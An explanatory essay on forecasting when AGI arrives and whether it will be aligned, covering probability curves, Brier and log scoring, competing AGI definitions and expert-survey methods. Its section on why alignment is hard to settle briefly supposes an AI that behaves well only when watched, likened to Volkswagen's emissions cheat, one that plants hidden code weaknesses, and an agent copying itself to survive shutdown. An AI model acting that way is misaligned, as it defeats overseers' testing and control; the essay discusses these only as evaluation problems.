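# Forecasting when AGI will arrive and whether it will be aligned: why the probabilities are unreliable and what forecasting can still offer

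## Forecasts, probabilities and how they are scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters try to estimate when it will arrive and whether it will be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is usually called a timeline.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from surveys of AI researchers, websites that pool their users' guesses, models built by research groups, and interviews with heads of AI companies. Over the past five years the forecast dates have moved from the middle of the century toward the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. The dates have not converged. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the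 careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared five groups of forecasters and concluded that none of the forecasts looked especially reliable, and that together they could neither show that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

To see why, it helps to know what these forecasts consist of and how to tell a good one from a bad one.

### An arrival date is a distribution

A fuller forecast of when AGI will arrive than the single year most people name is a curve that gives, for every year, the chance that AGI has arrived by then. This cumulative curve starts near zero, never falls, and levels off at the chance the forecaster gives to AGI ever arriving. The median is the year it crosses 50%. The years it crosses 10% and 90% bound an 80% interval, and the forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive within it.

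The philosopher Toby Ord set out one such curve in *Broad Timelines* (2026). It belonged to Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. The milestone was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Adding up the chances that Ord gives for each US presidential term produces these points:

| Date | Chance of arrival by then |
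|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| January 2029 (end of the current term) | 28% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033 (end of the next term) | 63% |
| January 2037 (end of the term after that) | 76% |
| Some year after 2050 | 90% |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI is 2030, which was four years away when Ord wrote. Ord objects that nearly everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean roughly three to five, although Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within one year and another 10% that it would take more than 25. Forecasts of AGI typically have a long right tail, because it cannot arrive in the past but could arrive arbitrarily late. Ord's own forecast, for a somewhat different milestone, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

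The mode of a distribution, its peak, can also mislead. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he put only 27% on arrival by then. *AI 2027* was set in its authors' most likely year, and in the winter of 2025–26 several newspapers compared that year with a newer median and reported a delay. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the two statistics were not comparable. Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 when the scenario came out to the end of 2030 by January 2026, but that shift is smaller than the gap between 2027 and the end of 2030.

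One point on a probability curve is also a poor guide to the rest of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The researchers' combined curve reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, a gap of ten years. It reached 50% in 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. Each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then fitted a distribution to each person's answers and merged the results. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that these two steps require a number of judgement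 calls.

Then there is the chance that AGI does not come at all, which a median can hide completely. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts and experienced forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050. But the panel answered in two stages. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Only on the assumption that this happens did the experts put 25% on 2039, 50% on 2050 and 75% on 2065. Multiplying through by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60%. So the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and the date at which it passes even odds falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since medians over different people do not strictly multiply.)

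Other forecasts rest on different assumptions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, gives a 35–65% chance that Kokotajlo's milestone arrives before 2028, far above the curve in the table. That figure assumes nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and it does not account for the chance that somebody will.

### Whether alignment succeeds

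The second quantity is alignment success, which means that people build AI at or beyond human level without a catastrophe caused by its pursuing unintended goals. Because this either happens or doesn't, a forecaster needs to give only one probability, not a curve.

A forecast of an alignment catastrophe needs a condition and a deadline. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 90% chance that alignment succeeds. Her chance of an alignment catastrophe this century is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. A colleague who says 10% may hold the same view but be assuming that AGI arrives. The forecast should also specify which harms count. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion before the end of 2050. That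 question has a yes-or-no answer and a date, but it covers accidents and deliberate misuse as well as misalignment, and most events that would count are far less severe than the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers.

### What the percentages mean

When an insurer puts the yearly chance of a flood at 2%, the number summarises a record of houses and floods. No such record lies behind a 10% chance of AGI by 2027. The number expresses a degree of belief, and the standard way to pin it down is with a bet: at 10%, a forecaster should be indifferent between $10 in cash and a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives in time. (Whether such numbers deserve any trust for one-off events is a matter of long dispute.)

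Even a forecaster with a detailed model ends up relying on judgement. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model gave one of its authors, Brendan Halstead, a 70% probability that by January 2030 the leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than give up AI for coding, and nearly 90% by 2035. He explains in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this felt too confident, partly because the model leaves out unknown factors, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That may well have been wise, but he had no data showing that he should subtract ten points rather than twenty.

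One can still check degrees of belief against what happens, if there are enough events. A forecaster is calibrated when events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, events she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 26 days out of 100, Ann says "26%" every morning. Bea says "90%" on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. On the other 80 she says "10%", and it rains on 8. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Bea's forecasts help people decide whether to carry an umbrella, because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters call this ability discrimination or resolution.

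### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known, and the common ones reward both virtues. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and over the hundred days Ann averages 0.19 and Bea 0.09. The logarithmic score, for which lower is also better, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

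Suppose one person gives an event a 10% probability, another gives it 50%, and it happens. The first person's Brier score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and their logarithmic score is −ln(0.1) = 2.30. The second person's scores are (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and −ln(0.5) = 0.69. The table also includes the scores if the event does not happen, and the scores of a third person who said 1%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
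|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. If an event happens, having forecast it at 1% instead of 10% adds only 0.17 to the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, but doubles the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit. A forecast of 0% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for unprecedented events, which forecasters are easily tempted to rule out too confidently.

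Statisticians call both rules proper because a forecaster expects her best score when she states the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected Brier score is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q. Overstating the probability to sound alarming, or understating it to sound sober, therefore makes her expected score worse.

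### Why one outcome settles so little

In the worked example, the person who said 50% scored better than the person who said 10%, but 10% may still have been the better forecast. An event with a true chance of 10% happens one time in ten, and whenever it does, someone who said 50% gets a better score than someone who correctly said 10%.

Repetition fixes this, but slowly. If twenty unrelated questions each have a true chance of 10%, a forecaster who says 10% every time will get a worse total Brier score than one who says 50% only about once in 400 tries. Disagreements about AGI are often finer, more like 10% against 20%. Compared with a rival who says 20% every time, the better forecaster is still behind about 13% of the time after twenty questions, and about 4% of the time after a hundred.

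The questions also have to be unrelated. Splitting a timeline into yearly questions (AGI by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on) and scoring each as its date passes produces many scores, but they all depend on a single event. A forecaster who is wrong about that event will be wrong year after year for the same reason.

### What made forecasting succeed elsewhere

The best evidence that people can forecast world events with skill comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that the average expert on politics did little better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing will change. Then, from 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers led the winning team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions. The top 2%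 or so of their volunteers, whom they named superforecasters, mostly stayed near the top in later years, which is hard to explain by luck.

The conditions made forecasting easier. Most questions closed within a year, and each had written resolution criteria, which determine whether the event has happened. Forecasters saw their scores within months and could correct themselves. Most questions also had a base rate to start from, meaning how often events of that kind had happened before, such as how often sitting leaders lose office in a given year or how often ceasefires hold.

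Some questions about AI meet these conditions quite well. In April 2026 LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR publishes measurements of this, so the panel had a current value to start from and less than nine months to wait for the result.

Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to score. The median date among LEAP's experts is around 2050, so scoring their forecasts could take decades, though the wait is only a year or two if Lifland and colleagues are right. The question is also unclear because definitions of AGI differ. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already qualified; he would set the bar higher but grants that the point is debatable. LEAP avoids this problem by asking whether most of its own panellists will agree that AGI exists, but that makes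 the forecast partly about opinion. Forecasters also lack feedback. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, had moved to 2027 by the end of 2022, and later moved back to the end of 2030. None of these revisions followed from a resolved forecast of AGI. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and add that historical analogies are of limited value for something unprecedented.

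Forecasts about whether AGI will be aligned are even harder to score than forecasts about when it will arrive. They cannot be scored until AGI exists. After that, a failure could become apparent at any time, but success has no clear date, because a system that has behaved well for five years may still misbehave in the sixth. Someone therefore has to choose a cutoff date for scoring. The worst failures might leave nobody to score the forecasts. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown also cannot be scored if one occurs, so governments that respond to a warning by slowing development make it harder to learn whether the warning was accurate.

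It is therefore unclear how far a superforecaster's record carries over. 80,000 Hours warns that skill at forecasting near-term current events may not generalise to distant and radically novel ones. Superforecasters have also recently underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where probabilities come from calculation or a long record, as with dice or house fires, from uncertainty, where the case is too unlike others for any record to supply them. Tetlock's questions fell between the two, close enough to risk for practice to help. Questions about AGI and alignment are close to the uncertainty end. Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues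 apply the term to AGI. A person can still hold a 10% degree of belief under uncertainty, or bet on it, but there is no record that would show a stranger why it should be 10% and not 40%.

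## Defining AGI and alignment so that a forecast can be settled

Nobody can score a forecast until someone has written down what counts as the event, who will check, and by what date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines these for a milestone much simpler than AGI. It asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Because "substantially help" is vague, the answer is yes only if the institute reports a solution and most of a group of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI.

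The median expert gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2040. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, but the forecast is still open because the institute's rules make it wait at least two years after publication before considering a solution for the prize. Unless the institute reports a solution sooner, the version of the question that closes at the end of 2027 could resolve "no" despite the proof.

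That gap between the written question and the event people care about is a few years at most, but it can be much wider for AGI.

### Three forecasts of AGI

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and the site combines them. In late 2026 Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had an estimate of April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money betting market that copies the question, reprints a version of the criteria. One system has to be able to do all of the following:

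- pass as human in a two-hour conversation, by text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask it
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large exam dataset, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS with its first answer

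The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for instance, describe its progress while it builds the car. A developer cannot simply combine four specialised programs.

These tests are concrete, but each is a stand-in for something broader. None of them shows whether a system could do a job for a month. The system must pass the conversation test "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough. The conversation test also depends on what companies allow. A judge can ask for something that violates the developer's terms of service, and a system trained to refuse will reveal that it is a machine, however capable it is.

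The question can resolve without anyone running the tests at all. A confident and credible statement from the developers is enough, and so is a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he picks. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny market, traders put 76% on the winning system not really being AGI. (Metaculus has an easier AGI question too, with no robot. One of its tests is exploring all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, so its date may depend on whether anyone bothers to try.)

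In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP a definition of AGI based on jobs. To qualify, a commercially available system must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, someone better than about nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise if people get better at their jobs.

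This definition is much closer to what most people mean by AGI, but it has some odd consequences. If a bookkeeper costs $40 an hour, a system that does the same work for $190 passes, though few firms would buy it. The system can also be unable to do a tenth of every job, and if that tenth includes signing off the accounts, the firm still needs an accountant. The definition also doesn't specify whether to count tasks by number, hours or value.

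Checking the milestone properly would mean comparing a system with top professionals in hundreds of occupations. LEAP instead resolves its forecast by a vote of the panel, whose members may not all apply the same standard. A footnote in the institute's own write-up describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

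The last of the nine forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't define AGI or give a probability. The deadline is also unclear, because the report comes out in October and grades its forecasts in the next edition, when nearly three months of 2027 would remain.

The other eight forecasts name events, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable when an AI agent buys something. The State of AI Report has graded its own forecasts since 2018, and its record shows why naming events helps. In 2025 it forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases completed by AI agents, and that spending on advertising to such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, but nobody could establish either figure, and the report graded the forecast a miss. In 2018 it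 forecast that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion". It graded this "partial", with the comment "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), concludes that nobody can grade "AGI 2027", but offers two defences of it. The first is that the phrase may be more rhetoric than measurement. The second is that leaving out the definition may be the honest choice, since a strict one pushes the date back and a loose one lets people say that AGI is already here. The second defence has some merit, but without a definition, one reader in late 2027 can call the forecast right and another can call it wrong, and neither can show that the other is mistaken.

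| | Metaculus | LEAP | State of AI Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Assemble a model car | None | Not stated |
| Cost limit | None | Five times human labour | Not stated |
| What must be public | A description of the system | A commercial product | Not stated |
| Who decides | A demonstration, the developers or a committee of three | A majority of the panel | The report's own team |

A system that could do all office work but couldn't operate a robot would meet LEAP's definition but not Metaculus's. A system that passed Metaculus's four tests but lost track of any project longer than a week would meet Metaculus's definition but not LEAP's. If a company built AGI and kept it secret, neither forecast would resolve. Sarma and colleagues recommend distinguishing when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society.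 They note that productivity gains across US manufacturing took two to four decades to follow electrification, although software spreads much faster.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that forecasting platforms' dates are probably too early, because the platforms need checkable criteria and narrow targets are easier to hit. That seems right for exam scores but is less clear for the model car, because a company that had automated every desk job might never build one.

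### Uneven ability

The choice of definition would matter less if machines improved at everything at the same rate, because a system that met one definition would soon meet the others. People's abilities do tend to go together. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly learn a new job, remember last week's meeting and notice when a plan has gone wrong. This lets examiners test people on a few skills and assume many others.

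AI systems don't follow the human pattern. In October 2026, a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two leading models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to work with. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the other achieved 2%.

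Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related milestones, and results like these suggest that AI may reach several of them at different times. One proposed milestone is AI that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and another is AI that automates nearly all of AI research. These two now seem unlikely to arrive close together. Ten years ago it would have been natural to guess that they would, on the assumption that a machine capable of historic mathematics could do most other intellectual work as well.

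Definitions also differ in whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to score AI in ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory. On this measure, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. If the areas count equally, a system with full marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90%. LEAP's definition doesn't let strength in one occupation make up for weakness in another, so AGI has not arrived if AI falls short in even one. The more uneven AI's abilities are, the more the arrival dates under these two kinds of definition will differ.

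The right definition depends on what the forecast is for. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants at an expert meeting in January 2026 found definitions built on benchmarks poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or change military outcomes. A labour ministry would care more about LEAP's definition.

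### Why alignment is harder to settle

A system can demonstrate the abilities that define AGI, whichever definition is used, but alignment is a claim about what the system would do in every situation it might meet, including ones nobody has tried.

Even the simplest version of the problem needs a lot of tests. Suppose a system completes 10,000 test tasks without doing anything its developers would object to. The usual statistical bound, at 95% confidence, is that it fails on no more than about 3 tasks in 10,000. If it then does a million tasks a day, it could still fail about 300 times a day. The bound holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the real work.

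Test results may not show whether an AI system is aligned, because the system might behave differently when it is being tested. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only while the tests were running. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for an advanced AI system would be to observe how it acts when it could do serious harm and get away with it, but running that experiment would risk the harm itself.

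Passing alignment tests is stronger evidence of alignment the more often a badly aligned system would fail them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system behaves well only when it expects misbehaviour to be caught. If such a system would still misbehave in 5% of tests, 50 clean tests cut that probability to about 2%. If it would never misbehave in a test, no number of clean tests would lower the probability. The developer doesn't know which case applies, and systems that are better at recognising tests will presumably fail fewer of them.

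A good record is also evidence mainly about the system that was observed, in the conditions where it was observed. If a model is too weak to get around its safeguards, its good behavior provides little evidence about a successor that could get around them. Even the same system, if it were given most of a company's software to write, might leave a weakness in the code that nobody finds for years.

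Forecasters can settle questions about particular failures. The State of AI Report predicts for 2027 that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep running after the original is shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. Deaths can be counted, though people may disagree about the cause. But, as with LEAP's question about smaller disasters, a "yes" would not necessarily mean that alignment had failed.

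The absence of a catastrophe is even harder to interpret. If none has happened by 2050, that could be because developers solved alignment, kept badly aligned systems under tight control, or got lucky, or because nobody built AGI. A cutoff date makes the forecast scorable, but the outcome wouldn't show whether the systems were aligned.

### Letting a panel decide

When no measurement can settle a question, a forecaster can predict what a group of experts will conclude, as in LEAP's AGI question. An earlier LEAP question shows how easily such forecasts go wrong.

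Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can unload a dishwasher, though not as fast as most people. With rapid progress, AI can outperform every freelance programmer and write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Moderate progress falls between the two. The survey then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The institute plans to hold that vote in December 2030.

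The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the first version of the report presented as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate who is predicted to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning the election.

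A pseudonymous writer, titotal, worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Take a panellist who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance she should give to a "rapid" verdict is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361,

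or about 36%. The figure is well above her own belief because there are many more worlds in which the panel can be wrong in that direction. If she thought the panel equally likely to err either way, 10% of the time, the answer would be 28%.

Working backwards from a forecast is more worrying, because a reader who sees only a panellist's probability of a "rapid" verdict can't tell how likely she thinks rapid progress is. Suppose she gave the verdict a 23% chance. With the 90% and 20% figures, her probability of rapid progress would be (0.23 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 4%. If she expected the panel to be wrong 10% of the time in either direction, it would be about 16%. If she thought the panel infallible, it would be 23%.

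The survey asked about the share of votes rather than the verdict, so the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, the panel has 57 members, of whom 49 will vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. Under a squared-error rule, the best answer is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 votes (37%). Under an absolute-error rule, it is the median, which is 13 votes (23%) because the panellist puts 77% on the 13-vote outcome. The post gives 20 and 11 votes instead. Those figures fit if 11 panellists, not 13, vote "rapid" when progress isn't rapid, so the 13 is probably a slip.

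| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes if it isn't | Best answer, squared error | Best answer, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 13 | 21 (37%) | 13 (23%) |
| 49 | 11 | 20 (35%) | 11 (19%) |

LEAP scored answers by squared error, according to titotal. Under that rule, a panellist who believed there was a 23% chance of rapid progress should have answered about 37%, even though she was sure the vote share wouldn't be 37%. Probably few people did this in the middle of a long survey. At least one experienced forecaster on the panel later said he had misunderstood the question. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% can't be corrected.

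The institute's researchers asked about the panel because they wanted to score their forecasters, and in 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true. They also trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of a stubborn expert, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. If Bob is asked what his peers will say, his answer is useful, and the researchers can reward him for being accurate. But titotal replied that one question can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panel votes at random.

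Karger also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that as fair. The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". As a fix, titotal proposed asking people directly how likely rapid progress is and adding separate questions about how the panel will vote, which the institute could still score.

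LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids part of the trouble by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, rather than the size of the vote. But the panel will still have to agree on what the words mean, which is hard. Bouchard considered the slow scenario nearly AGI or AGI outright, and one of the report's authors replied that some people thought it had already happened. AI's uneven ability adds to the difficulty. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. That description no longer fits mathematics, but a voter who looked at household robots might still choose the slow scenario.

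A panel vote would be much less useful for judging forecasts about alignment. Suppose a future panel would call 95% of aligned systems aligned, but also 90% of misaligned ones, because a misaligned system that hides it well looks almost the same from outside. A forecaster who gives alignment an 80% chance should then give a favourable verdict a 94% chance. One who gives alignment only a 20% chance should give that verdict a 91% chance. The vote would settle the question formally, but because the two predictions differ by only three percentage points, the result would provide little evidence about which forecaster was better.

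## What surveys of AI researchers measure

Analysts calculated the widely quoted date of 2047 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from the answers of more than a thousand researchers. Other reasonable ways of asking the question and combining the answers move the date by decades.

### From the questionnaire to the headline

The forecast comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace, head of the research project AI Impacts, has run four times. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round, from December 2024.

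Grace describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, which was everyone whose contact details they could find. They paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that it would neither attract nor deter people with strong views on AI risk. About 15% took part. The median response rate across 199 surveys of all kinds is 26%, but surveys sent to many people get lower rates, and around 10% would have been normal for this one.

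A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), doubted the value of a survey that 85% of people ignored. She or he argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened it and would have answered differently. That objection applies mostly to the survey's questions about extinction. For arrival dates, the known imbalance among respondents is modest and probably made the forecast slightly later, the opposite of what the objection would suggest. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and Grace and colleagues found that they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

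Whom a survey invites can affect its results far more than who replies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff may know more, or people who expect fast progress may be keener to work there. The percentages are consistent with both explanations. Sarma and colleagues raise a milder version of the same worry about surveys of AI researchers, who may have entered the field because they were optimistic about it.

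The survey takes about 15 minutes. To cover more topics, AI Impacts asks most questions of only a random fraction of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts randomly chose half the respondents to receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked them for a number of years for each. It gave the other half three numbers of years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI) and asked for a probability for each.

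A respondent in the first group who gave the median answers would put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts also need her probability for every other year, so they fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, so it can match any two of her points but not usually all three. Here it comes within a few years of each.

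The fitted curve does much worse for some other respondents. One gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, found that the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. By his informal count, the fits were extremely poor for more than 15% of the data. Surprisingly, the combined forecast barely changed when he substituted curves that pass through all three points.

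The last step is to average the respondents' probabilities for each year. In the 2022 survey, the average reached 50% by 2060 for HLMI and by 2164 for FAOL. In the 2023 survey, it reached 50% by 2047 for HLMI and by 2116 for FAOL.

### Two ways to change the answer

In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for HLMI and FAOL were more than 60 years apart, even though the two sound like almost the same event. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The surveys randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so a difference in opinion between the two groups can't explain the gap.

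Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they offer several guesses. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who get the FAOL question have also just estimated when machines will replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they think will be among the last to go, most often one in computing or mathematics. Those earlier questions may make the obstacles to full automation more vivid. Some respondents may also have pictured firms replacing their workers, although they were asked to consider only what is feasible.

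Whether the question asks for years or probabilities also has a large effect on the answers. These are the median answers from Adamczewski's tables. The first column of figures is from people asked for years, and the other two are from people asked for probabilities.

| Milestone | Wait for a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the longest date offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
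| FAOL | 70 years | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

Respondents who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave a median of only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The typical researcher's estimate of the chance that machines will outdo people at everything within 20 years is therefore 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on what the question calls the milestone and whether it asks for a date or a probability.

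The same thing happens with milestones that are much easier to picture. Among people asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among people asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

After curve fitting, the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI is 17 years among respondents asked for years and 34 among those asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues give the two groups equal weight, which produces their headline of 24 years, or 2047. Asking everybody for years would have made the headline about 2040, and asking everybody for probabilities would have made it about 2057. They say they don't know which question gives more accurate forecasts, so equal weighting is defensible, but the 2047 date partly reflects a decision to split the sample in half.

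Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the earlier HLMI date and one gave both. The organisers' summaries have sometimes emphasised the HLMI date too. AI Impacts opened *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) with "37 years until a 50% chance of HLMI" and acknowledged in brackets that leaving out the FAOL answers was biased.

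### Combining the answers

Even if everyone agreed on the question, someone would still have to combine hundreds of answers into one forecast. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. The median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

Averaging probabilities avoids this, since no forecast can exceed 100%. But the mean barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%, and the mean is 5.5%. If the first had said 0.1%, the mean would still be 5.05%.

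The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 1% becomes 1/99 and 10% becomes 1/9. For two forecasters, the method is to multiply the odds and take the square root:

√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 0.0335

Converting back gives 0.0335/1.0335, or 3.2%. With 0.1% in place of 1%, the odds are

√(1/999 × 1/9) ≈ 0.0105

and the combined probability is 1.0%. So when one forecaster becomes ten times more doubtful, the geometric mean of odds falls by about two-thirds, while the ordinary mean falls by less than a tenth.

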